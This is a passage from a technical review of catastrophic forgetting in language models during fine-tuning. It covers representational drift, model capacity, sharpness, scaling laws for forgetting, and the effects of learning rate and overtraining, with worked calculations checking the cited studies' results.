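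This supports the premise that new facts damage old ones through similar keys, but the damage looked more like erosion than a common shift. The hidden states of the old subjects moved relative to one another, whereas a pure shift would have kept their relative positions the same. Palit and colleagues' theory also predicts erosion here, because the new places belonged to real countries that were also the answers to old questions.

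A fixed preference for certain words explains little of the forgetting in ordinary post-training. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, compared 14 pairs of models before and after further training, and looked for a fixed correction to the logits of up to 4,096 common tokens that would restore the original predictions on web text. The best correction recovered 9.8% of the loss. For the two Qwen models with extra mathematics training, which had lost the most, it recovered only about 1%, even with an added adjustment to the model's overall confidence. However, Yang's corrections did not vary with context, whereas Palit and colleagues calculated a separate one for each attribute. Yang's test would therefore mostly miss a shift that favours new employers only when an employer's name should come next.

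Subtracting a shift also works only if the rest of the network still fits the old facts. In the associative memory, the readout weights for the red answers changed by only about 5% during the collapse, so the old hidden states could still produce the right answers once the shift was subtracted. But in the models that Han and colleagues trained on Korean, the output embeddings of words rare in the new text had drifted, and editing them after training undid less than 5% of the forgetting.

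## When knowledge is erased through drift and limited capacity

Subtracting the common shift did not reverse the slower, fact-specific erosion that Palit and colleagues also found. If fine-tuning continues for long enough, small random changes to the weights can also add up and permanently destroy representations that the model no longer uses. A model with little spare capacity may also be unable to learn new material without overwriting the old.

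### A language with rules to delete

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied how a hidden ability turns into an erased one. They used an artificial grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model, so that they would know the language's structure exactly. A sentence starts as one symbol, which expands into a pair. Each symbol in that pair expands into another pair, and after four rounds the sentence has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each level has 24 symbols, and each symbol has six alternative expansions, which work like synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from a sentence to the tree of expansions that produced it.

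This grammar allows about 11 trillion sentences. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on random samples of them, then fine-tuned it on sentences that used only three of each symbol's six expansions. The fine-tuning data contained no new rules and no penalty for using the omitted expansions.

A person who moves from London to New York may stop saying "lorry" but still understand it. The researchers tested these two abilities separately in the model. To test generation, they let the model write thousands of sentences, worked out the tree behind each one and counted how often it had used a deleted rule. To test representation, they replaced one expansion in a sentence with a deleted synonym and compared the model's hidden states for the two versions. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats the two expansions as synonyms. For comparison, they also swapped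 in a different symbol altogether, which showed how similar the hidden states would be if the model no longer treated the expansions as synonyms.

Before fine-tuning, half of the expansions in the sentences the model generated used rules that were about to be deleted, but that share soon fell to almost zero. The hidden states stayed nearly identical for orders of magnitude more steps before their similarity fell towards the level for unrelated symbols. Until then, given a sentence that began with deleted rules, the model could also predict the last token almost as well as the grammar allows.

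The model dropped low-level rules, which produce neighbouring tokens, before high-level ones. The time it took to drop a rule grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of expansions kept for each symbol and ℓ is the rule's level. When k was 3, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a weaker learning signal at higher levels. Deleting a high-level rule changes the probability of the next token less, because many lower-level choices lie between the rule and the token and average out much of the effect. Their calculation treats the model's features as fixed, but a network simplified in that way matched the real one only at the lowest level. They don't yet know why the formula also works at higher levels.

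### Steady pushes and random steps

Luo and colleagues propose that the two abilities disappear at different speeds because fine-tuning affects them differently. It consistently makes the model less likely to write the deleted rules. On average, it neither harms nor protects the model's representations of those rules, which change only because each batch is a random sample and moves the weights in a slightly different direction.

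If this is right, the two losses should depend differently on the learning rate η. The Adam optimizer moves each weight by roughly η per step, whether its gradient is large or small. If all the steps have the same sign, the weight's distance from its starting point after t steps is

distance = ηt.

If the signs are random, the distance is η(s₁ + s₂ + … + s(t)), where each s is +1 or −1. Squaring the sum gives t terms equal to 1 and many cross terms, such as s₁s₂, which average to zero. The mean squared distance is therefore η²t, and the typical distance is

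distance ≈ η√t.

Moving a weight by a distance D thus takes D/η steps in the same direction, or about (D/η)² steps in random directions. The table shows the number of steps for D = 0.01.

| Learning rate | Consistent steps | Random steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A learning rate ten times lower should therefore delay suppression tenfold and the loss of representations a hundredfold. It should also do less damage for the same amount of learning, because ten times as many steps at a tenth of the rate produce the same consistent movement but only about 0.3 times (0.1 × √10) the random movement. Consistent with this, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) found that higher learning rates changed the hidden states of real language models more at the same training loss.

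Luo and colleagues tested the prediction with three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The suppression curves coincided when plotted against ηt, and the representation curves did so when plotted against η²t. Late in training, the weights' overall distance from their pretrained values also grew roughly as √t.

Such slow movement is called representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines it as a change in a network's representation of a task that does not reverse and does not affect performance on that task. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) notes that the noise in gradient descent can keep moving representations after the loss has reached its minimum. In the grammar experiment, performance on the fine-tuning data stays good throughout, but the same movement eventually destroys the model's knowledge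 of the deleted rules. The output embeddings that Han and colleagues studied also drifted, but in consistent steps, so their movement follows the first formula.

### Testing the noise explanation

Besides random noise, the ordinary loss might eventually destroy the representations of deleted rules, because it keeps making those rules less probable even after the model has stopped using them. To test this, Luo and colleagues dropped a token from the loss once its logit was more than 8 below the highest one, which makes it less than about 1/3,000 as probable as the top token. The model's use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, as expected, but their representations decayed on the same curve as before, so continued suppression was not the cause. The change does not remove other consistent pressures, such as any that improve predictions for the kept rules at the expense of unused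 features, but those would not produce the observed dependence on η².

Two other changes to training moved the slow loss in opposite directions without affecting the fast one. The first pulls every weight a little towards its pretrained value θ₀ at each step:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ).

The constant λ sets the strength of the pull. In a simple random walk, the pull would limit the typical distance to about √(η/2λ). With a strong enough pull, the model stopped writing the deleted rules but kept their representations for the whole run.

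Weight decay uses the same formula with zero in place of θ₀, so it pulls the weights from their pretrained values toward zero over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. If this was shorter than the time that noise alone needed to erase the representations, they disappeared sooner. Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory of image classifiers also predicts that weight decay slowly erases hidden knowledge, but in the grammar, noise alone was enough to erase it.

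### From the grammar to French

Luo and colleagues also trained a transformer with 34 million weights on passages whose sentences switched randomly between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100. To test whether it could still represent the meaning of French sentences, they compared its hidden states for French sentences with those for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became more alike only after about 100 steps, which suggests that the model was losing this ability. After that point, a relevant French passage also stopped helping it predict the English sentence that followed.

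They then retrained copies of the model on the bilingual text. The copy from step 100 regained its French almost immediately, but copies from step 1,000 onwards needed nearly as much training as a model that had learned English but never French. Each step covered about 33,000 tokens, so the French was easy to recover after 3 million tokens of English and mostly gone after 33 million, compared with the 3.3 billion tokens used in pretraining. The pattern was similar with Turkish, which has less in common with English.

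This is good evidence that hidden knowledge of a natural language can become erased, but the cause is less certain than in the grammar, because the learning-rate test was run only on the grammar. Runs without weight decay showed the same trend, so weight decay is not the explanation. Evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on Python files rewritten in one style, such as four-space indentation throughout, and found a similar separation only in limited cases.

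All these experiments narrow the training data without adding new material. Fine-tuning usually does add new material, and the resulting updates could damage old representations consistently, and therefore much faster than noise would.

### When a model has no room left

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the storage capacity of small transformers by training them on random strings. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can only memorize them. The amount memorized rose with dataset size, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

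Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, argue that a model trained close to its capacity cannot absorb new information without overwriting old information. They first trained a small model from scratch on different mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving. No mixture gave a low loss in both languages, and mixtures that lowered the loss in one raised it in the other. Fine-tuning can't have caused this trade-off, because the model was never fine-tuned.

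They then fine-tuned two models on Spanish, each with 6 million weights. One had trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common recommendation for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. The other had trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, or about 100 billion in total. The fine-tuning loss was

L = L(Spanish) + λ · KL(original ‖ fine-tuned),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved from the original's. Here Marek and colleagues computed it on text that the original model had generated itself, which is a form of replay. The larger λ is, the more strongly it protects the old predictions. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one had to trade one language for the other.

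In another test, they set a target for the Spanish loss and varied λ. With weak protection, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With strong protection, small or heavily trained models failed to reach it within 100 passes through the data. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

Loss of access probably doesn't explain this tradeoff, because the KL term trains the model directly to keep its old predictions, which should restore anything that fine-tuning had only hidden. But limited capacity cannot explain most ordinary forgetting, because in larger tests replay reduced it far more than increasing the model's size did.

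Marek and colleagues did not measure how much information their models stored. They judged capacity by model size, length of training and pretraining loss, which they acknowledge are proxies. The idea of a "full" model is also loose. At 3.6 bits per weight, 6 million weights can memorize about 22 million bits. The lightly trained model had processed 120 million tokens. In another of their experiments, models of this size had a loss of 3.2 nats, or 4.6 bits, per token, and at that rate the text contains about 550 million bits that the model cannot predict. By this rough calculation, the training text held some 25 times as much information as the model could memorize, yet the model still had room for Spanish. Room for new learning may depend on how closely training has fitted the weights to the old data, since that determines how freely they can still change.

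### Sharpness as a rival explanation

Long pretraining can also make a model more fragile. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise in the old loss after fine-tuning as

forgetting ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights have moved and κ is the curvature of the old loss in that direction. In a "sharp" model, with high curvature, even a small movement does a lot of damage. Curvature along the fine-tuning direction grew as pretraining continued, so a heavily trained model could forget more even if it had room to spare.

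To test this, Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, using either a standard optimizer or one that favors weights where the loss stays low after a small change to them. After fine-tuning to the same level on code, the pretraining loss rose by 0.5 in the model trained with the standard optimizer and by 0.1 in the other. The second optimizer also led to less forgetting when both kinds of model started with the same pretraining loss. Briefly training an existing model with this optimizer reduced forgetting after mathematics training by 31%. That model had a billion weights and had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens.

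Rofin and colleagues found that forgetting in SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, rose suddenly at the point in pretraining when its developers began to lower the learning rate. If the model were only running out of capacity, one would expect a steadier rise. But lowering the learning rate also helps a model fit its data more closely, so the timing alone does not rule out limited capacity as the cause.

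The comparison at equal loss is harder to explain by capacity alone, because the proxies Marek and colleagues use would rate the two models as equally full. But sharpness does not explain why a small model trained on both languages from the start could not do well at both. Both probably matter, with sharpness affecting how much damage ordinary fine-tuning does and capacity setting the least damage possible. Repeating the Spanish experiment on flatter models with equal training would help separate their effects.

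Random steps make ‖Δ‖² grow in proportion to η²t, so by the formula, forgetting caused by noise should grow as κη²t. A sharper model (larger κ) should therefore lose its hidden knowledge sooner.

### How to tell that knowledge has gone

It is hard to tell from a model's ordinary output when a hidden ability is being erased, because the model has stopped using it either way. In the grammar, prompting didn't help either. When Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sentence that used deleted rules, it nearly always completed the sentence with kept rules, even while its representations of the deleted rules were intact. When those rules went from hidden to erased, the model lost its ability to interpret such a beginning. A developer who has fine-tuned a model on English could similarly ask it, in English, about a passage in French. If it answers well, it still understands French,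 even if it can't be prompted to write any.

The speed of relearning is another clue, but slow relearning can mean strong suppression as well as erasure. In the one grammar run where Luo and colleagues measured it, relearning began to slow down while the representations were still intact, because the model had to undo increasingly strong suppression. From the latest checkpoint, the model relearned all but the highest-level rules more slowly than a new network learned them.

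A matched control makes the speed of relearning easier to interpret. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught invented facts to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Zhou trained a control version on the same names and possible answers, but never on the links between them. Both versions then trained on about 3,000 other new facts. At the point of deepest forgetting, the first model relearned the links faster, needing about 18% fewer updates than an entirely new fact required. The saving was small, and the model had not completely forgotten the facts. When Zhou tried to force deeper forgetting, the model's general quality collapsed.

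Traces of a forgotten fact can also show up in the probability a model assigns to the fact's original wording. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned 20 facts one after another and then failed every question about some of them. The statements of those facts kept a median of 69% of the log-probability they had gained from training. Later facts with similar phrasing may account for part of this retained gain, so the figure needs a comparison with statements the model never saw.

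Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked for permanent loss in models with 6 and 7 billion weights that they had trained to forget certain data. After one round of unlearning, brief retraining on the same data brought accuracy on it back to about 77%, close to the original 79%. After many rounds, some models failed to recover even with this retraining. The recovery after one round doesn't prove that the knowledge had survived, because the retraining supplied the answers. And since a healthy model can learn data it has never seen, the later failures may reflect damage to the models' ability to learn as well as erasure.

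### How close large models are to either limit

None of these experiments locates the drift transition in a large model. As a rough guide, the bilingual model passed it after about 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00006. If the η²t rule held there too, a rate of 0.00001 would delay the transition to about 3,600 steps, which a short fine-tuning run might not reach but continued pretraining often would. The number of steps could be very different for other models and kinds of knowledge. Zheng and colleagues' model could still recover 96% of its old answers after more than 60,000 steps on new ones.

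Whether large models are near capacity depends on the measure. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per weight. They estimate that it could memorize 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text takes up 7 terabytes. Marek and colleagues cite models trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, but only small models can reach that ratio. A model with a trillion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens would have only 30 tokens per weight, close to the ratio for the lightly trained model in the Spanish experiment.

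Tests of rare facts suggest that models have less spare capacity. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,311 questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Even very large models therefore seem to lack facts that a bigger one would hold. This is consistent with a storage limit, but a model may also miss a fact because its training data rarely mentioned it.

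Marek and colleagues found more direct evidence when they fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. With the KL penalty, the model learned Verilog and kept nearly all of its accuracy on three general benchmarks, so it evidently had room for a new skill. However, those benchmarks cover science and common knowledge, and probably wouldn't show whether the model had lost obscure facts, which a nearly full model might forget first.

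## Scaling laws for the amount of forgetting

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how some quantity changes as models or datasets grow. Developers use such laws to forecast the pretraining loss of a large model from experiments with small ones. Most are power laws, in which multiplying the input by ten always multiplies the output by the same factor. Two studies have fitted such laws to forgetting. One predicts it mainly from the loss on the new data, and the other from the size of the model and the amount of new data. Both laws closely fit the results of their own experiments, but neither includes the learning rate or the length of pretraining, both of which affect forgetting.

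### A law based on the fine-tuning loss

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA at six ranks, from 8 (about 20 million trainable weights) to 256 (about 640 million). The training data was either OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or text from 100 news articles published after the model's release. Each run lasted 260 steps, and the scaling-law fit excludes the first 50.

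The measure of forgetting compares the fine-tuned model with the original on Wikipedia text. It is the usual cross-entropy loss, except that the target at each position is the original model's prediction and not the actual next token. If p stands for the original model's probabilities and q for the fine-tuned model's, then

forgetting = −Σ p(t) log q(t) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The entropy H(p) is the original model's uncertainty, which fine-tuning can't change. The score is therefore above zero even before fine-tuning, and only the KL term measures how far the predictions have moved from the original model's.

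Accuracy alone would miss much of this movement. After 200 steps on OpenOrca, the model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but its answers differed from the original model's on 32.8% of the questions. Newly correct answers offset most of the newly incorrect ones, as they did in Harmon and colleagues' question-by-question comparisons.

The 32.8% of answers that changed include some that corrected a mistake and some that swapped one wrong answer for another, so the share the model forgot is smaller. Let x be the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and y the share that went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points, so x − y = 2.1, and x + y is at most 32.8, which puts x between 2.1% and 17.5%. Kalajdzievski's measure counts every change as forgetting, including the improvements.

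The main result is a straight line:

forgetting = s − c × (fine-tuning loss).

For OpenOrca, c is 1.73 and s is 2.05, so lowering the loss by 0.1 adds about 0.17 to forgetting. The line explains 94.5% of the variance. For the news articles, c is 1.06 and s is 3.13, and the line explains 97.4% of the variance. The points for all six ranks lie near the same line, so a smaller adapter forgets less mainly because it has learned less.

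A longer formula predicts forgetting from the number of trained weights P and the number of steps N:

forgetting = K − C [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ.

For OpenOrca, the published constants are K = 0.986, C = 0.0035, a = 388,000, b = 23.6, α = 0.035, β = 0.147 and ρ = 7.69. At rank 8, the formula gives forgetting of 0.71 after 50 steps and 0.87 after 260. Raising the rank from 8 to 256 at step 260 increases it to 0.92. Training about five times as long therefore adds 0.16, more than three times the 0.05 added by training 32 times as many weights.

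Kalajdzievski concludes that neither stopping early nor training fewer weights avoids forgetting, since both reduce it only by giving up some of the learning. The evidence for this is weaker than the R² values suggest. Each line is based on six runs, and successive points within a run are not independent. Forgetting rises and the loss falls more or less steadily during training, so the two would correlate strongly even if neither determined the other.

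When tested on other training methods, the straight line's R² dropped to 0.185, while that of the formula with P and N was still 0.871. The test included full fine-tuning, LoRA at ranks of 1,000 and 2,500, training only the top three layers, and IA3, which trains 1.1 million weights. Models trained with IA3 or only on the top three layers forgot more than the line predicted from their fine-tuning loss. Two methods can therefore learn equally well and forget different amounts, so some method might forget less than the line predicts.

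### A law based on model size and data

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on its pretraining text. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on about 100 tokens per weight. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 300,000 to 30 million tokens of one of 12 kinds of text, such as scientific papers from arXiv, computer code or emails from the company Enron. In some runs they also mixed in up to 5% pretraining text, a form of replay. They made 1,500 runs and took each measurement when the loss on unseen text of the new kind was lowest, since after that point the model mostly memorizes the new data.

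Their law is

rise in pretraining loss = A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of different fine-tuning tokens available, and p the share of pretraining text in the mix. The other letters are constants fitted separately to each kind of text. For arXiv papers, A is 1,523, B is 544, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and E is 0.06.

Take the smallest model and the largest dataset, with no pretraining text mixed in. D^β is 30 million to the power 0.30, or about 175, and N^α is 41 million to the power 0.74, or about 430,000. The rise is then

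1,523 × 175 / 430,000 + 0.06 ≈ 0.68.

If 1% of the mix is pretraining text, then 1 + Bp is 6.44, so the model forgets as much as one 6.44 times its size would with no pretraining text. This divides the first term by 6.44^0.74, or about 4, and the rise is only 0.22. The table gives the law's predictions for the smallest and largest models.

| Model size | arXiv tokens | Rise, no pretraining text | Rise, 1% pretraining text |
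|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 300,000 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 41 million | 30 million | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion | 300,000 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1.27 billion | 30 million | 0.11 | 0.07 |

A rise in loss of 0.68 halves the typical probability of the correct token, while a rise of 0.22 lowers it by a fifth. Bethune and colleagues write that 1% of pretraining text prevents forgetting, though for their smallest model "greatly reduces" would be more accurate. Adding this text barely impaired learning of the new domain. Most of the benefit comes from the first 1%. By the formula, a share of 0.1% would bring the rise from 0.68 to 0.51, and 5% would bring it to 0.11.

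In one run, the 1% came to about 600,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of the billions used in pretraining. But the text needs some variety. When the researchers restricted the supply of pretraining text and trained for a long time, the model overfitted to the few repeated passages, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

The benefit of mixing in pretraining text also depends on the new material. With the constants for a set of mathematics exercises, the same small model's loss would rise by 1.8 without pretraining text and by 0.12 with 1%. With the constants for Wikipedia, which is more like the pretraining data, the loss would rise by 0.17 without pretraining text and by 0.11 with 1%. A developer with a new kind of text can't know its constants in advance, and the researchers used 125 runs to fit each set.

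The constant E means that the loss would rise by about 0.06 even for an enormous model with hardly any new data. This rise comes from the learning rate. Pretraining usually ends with a very low rate, which settles the weights and lowers the loss. Fine-tuning here used a constant rate several times higher than that final one, which undoes part of the benefit even if the model trains only on its old data. For the 1.27-billion-weight model in the table, E makes up more than half of the predicted rise of 0.11, so most of that "forgetting" would come from the learning rate rather than from the arXiv papers.

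To test the law's predictions, the researchers fitted it without the largest model or the largest datasets. It predicted the pretraining losses of the excluded runs with an average error of 0.73%. When they fitted it only to models of up to 334 million weights and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, the error for larger models and datasets was 0.83%. Predicting from smaller runs saves computation, since a run at the smaller scale took under half an hour on four GPUs and one at the largest took up to seven hours on eight.

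These percentages are relative to the whole loss, not to the rise in loss. On a loss of 3, an error of 0.83% is 0.025, nearly a quarter of a rise of 0.11. A version of the formula that left out each model's starting loss still had an error of only 1.05%. So the law predicts a model's loss after fine-tuning much more precisely than it predicts how much the model will have forgotten.

### Whether larger models forget more

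Under Bethune and colleagues' law, making a model ten times larger reduces the avoidable rise in loss on arXiv text to about a fifth. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found that larger models forget more. The study trained BLOOMZ models of four sizes on five writing tasks in a row, such as simplifying a text and composing a headline. The average fall in MMLU score, relative to the starting score, grew from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest. Kalajdzievski accepted this finding and suggested that larger models forget more because they reach a lower fine-tuning loss, but tested only one model size.

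The raw scores suggest a less interesting explanation. The MMLU questions and the reading questions, which come from a set of English exams, all have four options, so guessing scores 25% on both.

| Model size | MMLU before | MMLU after | Reading before | Reading after | Share of above-chance reading score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 | 23.8 | 36.8 | 27.3 | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 | 24.5 | 42.7 | 30.1 | 71% |
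| 3 billion | 30.0 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 31.4 | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 | 25.6 | 48.8 | 33.1 | 66% |

On MMLU, all four models ended with similar scores close to chance, as Luo, Yang and colleagues point out. The smallest had started only two points above chance, so its score had little room to fall. The reading scores are more informative because they stayed above chance. The larger models lost more points there too, but the largest lost the smallest share of its original margin above chance.

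In the same study, earlier training affected forgetting at least as much as model size did. MMLU accuracy fell from 37.3% to 24.1% for LLaMA 7B and from 39.3% to 29.9% for Alpaca, which is the same model after general instruction tuning.

Most later studies found either that larger models forget less or that there is no clear trend with size. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forgot slightly less after training on a specialist domain, and less after instruction tuning. Thede and colleagues measured many kinds of behaviour and found no consistent relationship with size, with a few exceptions such as citing sources, where small models lost more.

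The disagreement therefore comes largely from how forgetting is measured. A larger model has more points to lose on a benchmark, but its general ability to predict text seems to decline less when it is trained on the same new data. It is unknown how far this trend continues, because Bethune and colleagues' largest model is small by current standards. Their law would predict a rise of almost exactly E for a model with a trillion weights, so we can learn little from it at that scale except that the learning rate matters.

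### The learning rate

Bethune and colleagues set the learning rate by the same rule throughout, and Kalajdzievski's laws have no term for it. But Rofin and colleagues found that the learning rate changes how much a model forgets for a given amount of learning. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each on conversations at a range of learning rates, then gave them six tests of general ability. At any given training loss, models trained at higher rates scored lower on those tests, so a law based on the fine-tuning loss alone can't describe the effect of the learning rate.

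They attribute this to large steps being less efficient. Along individual training steps, they found that the change in the model's hidden states grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while the improvement in the loss levelled off. Suppose, for illustration, that a step of size a rotates the hidden states by a and lowers the loss by a − a²/2. A step of 0.2 then lowers the loss by 0.18, which is 1.1 units of rotation per unit of improvement. A step of 1 lowers it by 0.5, which is 2 units of rotation per unit of improvement. In this example, the model trained with larger steps reaches the same loss sooner, but its hidden states have moved 80% further from the original model's.

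Training settings such as the learning rate can have a large effect on forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the damage to general abilities, with comparable performance on the target domain. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach searched over learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples used in each training step). When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools, a run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored only 1.03 points below the best run on the new task, but 9.27 points above it on a set of older abilities.

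Choosing a run only by its score on the new task can therefore lead to much more forgetting. On chemistry questions, the settings with the best combined result gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 on the older abilities. The settings with the highest chemistry score gained 2.2 points more but lost a further 7.1 on the older abilities. This kind of selection may partly explain many reports of severe forgetting.

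A low learning rate doesn't always solve the problem, though. On questions from the US bar exam, the best combined result was a gain of 23.3 points with a loss of 9.9. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 2 points, the gain shrank to 7.3. Lin and colleagues also tried LoRA, averaging the old and new model weights, and their own method of weighting tokens differently in the training loss, but none of these removed the trade-off completely.

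Lower learning rates also take longer and eventually stop reducing forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained small English models to a fixed loss on Spanish. Below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. When they mixed in old text, they could use a high rate and finish quickly without the forgetting it would otherwise cause.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of heavy forgetting during training. They tracked the loss on the new task and three measures of how far the weights had moved, but none clearly distinguished the runs with heavy forgetting from the others. This fits poorly with Kalajdzievski's straight-line relationship between fine-tuning loss and forgetting, which would have made the loss a good warning sign. Until someone finds a reliable sign, developers have to test the older abilities directly. They may need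 only a few tests, since three benchmarks, for general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led to the same choice of settings as the full set of nine categories.

The content of the new data can matter as much as the settings. Zheng and colleagues found that training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems lowered its average on general benchmarks, while training it on programming exercises at a low learning rate raised the average from 68.9 to 71.5. Neither law allows for such an improvement. Kalajdzievski's measure would count it as forgetting, and Bethune and colleagues' formula can only give a positive amount of forgetting.

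### The length of pretraining

Bethune and colleagues trained every model on roughly the same number of tokens per weight, so their law doesn't capture the effect of longer pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect using publicly released copies of OLMo-1B, an open model, from different points in pretraining. The later copies were always better before fine-tuning. But after instruction tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, both at following instructions and on several general benchmarks. The 3-trillion-token copy was about as good as one with half as much pretraining.

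They call this catastrophic overtraining and explain it with an experiment on smaller models. They pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

The quality of the final model therefore depends on two opposing effects. More pretraining lowers the loss before fine-tuning but increases the damage that fine-tuning does. The first effect is larger early in pretraining, and the second overtakes it later. A higher learning rate in fine-tuning changes the weights more, so extra pretraining becomes harmful sooner.

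Rofin and colleagues attribute the growing fragility to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining. In two models whose developers kept the rate constant for most of the run, they found that sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then climbed steeply. In OLMo-1B, the copies saved later in training had also reached lower learning rates, which could explain part of Springer and colleagues' main result. The falling rate is less likely to explain their experiment with small models, where the rate dropped to zero by the end of every run and longer runs still produced more fragile models.

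It is unclear how much overtraining matters in practice for large models. Springer and colleagues did not find it in a model with 7 billion weights after 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have trained for long enough to show it.

### Predicting the loss of single facts

Scaling laws describe average forgetting, but a developer may want to know whether a model will still give the right dose of a particular drug. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tried to estimate the risk of forgetting individual facts, using measurements taken before most of their fine-tuning runs. For each fact, they tracked the margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable of three alternatives. A fact counts as forgotten when its margin drops below zero.

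The researchers began with a first-order model, which assumes that a small change to the weights shifts each margin in proportion to the size of the change. To estimate these proportions, they nudged the weights in eight directions and measured how the margins changed. In models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, the predicted and actual changes in margins correlated at 0.974 to 0.998 at the lowest learning rate tested. However, five preregistered predictions of forgetting all failed.

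The researchers checked their linear approximation only on weight changes too small to represent forgetting. In the smallest model, losing a fact required a change about 18 times larger than any they had checked. A linear approximation that is almost exact for small changes can be useless for larger ones.

They therefore aimed for an upper limit on the risk. Let a be the distance from a fact's margin to a boundary just above zero, and let R measure how much the proportions themselves change during the run. The probability that the approximate margin crosses the boundary is at most

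exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3))),

provided that R is smaller than a. Here V is an estimate of the variance caused by the random order of the training examples, and c is the largest change that one step can cause. Take a hypothetical fact with a = 1, V = 0.05 and c = 0.1. If R is zero, the risk is at most 0.25%. If R is 0.6, the limit rises to 28%, which is too high to be reassuring.

Ignoring R gave a simplified limit low enough to classify most facts as safe, but in further runs it failed in 14 of 112 experimental conditions. The full formula, which gives no guarantee for facts whose R is at least as large as a, held in every condition. All 34 facts that broke the simplified limit had an R that large. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the results, but it also held in 43 new conditions, where only three facts broke the simplified limit.

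The method is far from a practical guarantee. The runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps and used plain gradient descent. With Adam, the effects of the nudges stopped being proportional after about ten steps. The computation needed for the measurements also grows with the square of the length of the run. Most of the facts with a large R survived, so a fact without a guarantee will not necessarily be forgotten.

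### What a change in predictions can mean

The main limit of both scaling laws is that they can't distinguish erasure from loss of access, because they measure how much a model's predictions change. In the earlier example of a common shift, the probability of the correct answer, Oslo, fell from 84% to 27% although the fact was intact, which raised the loss on that word by more than 1.1. Erasing part of the fact could also lower the probability to 27%, and the measured forgetting would be the same under both laws.

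The loss on pretraining text can rise even when a model has forgotten nothing. Marek and colleagues began each passage with a marker for the dataset it came from. They note that a general marker would have raised the measured loss, because it would not have indicated which kind of text followed.

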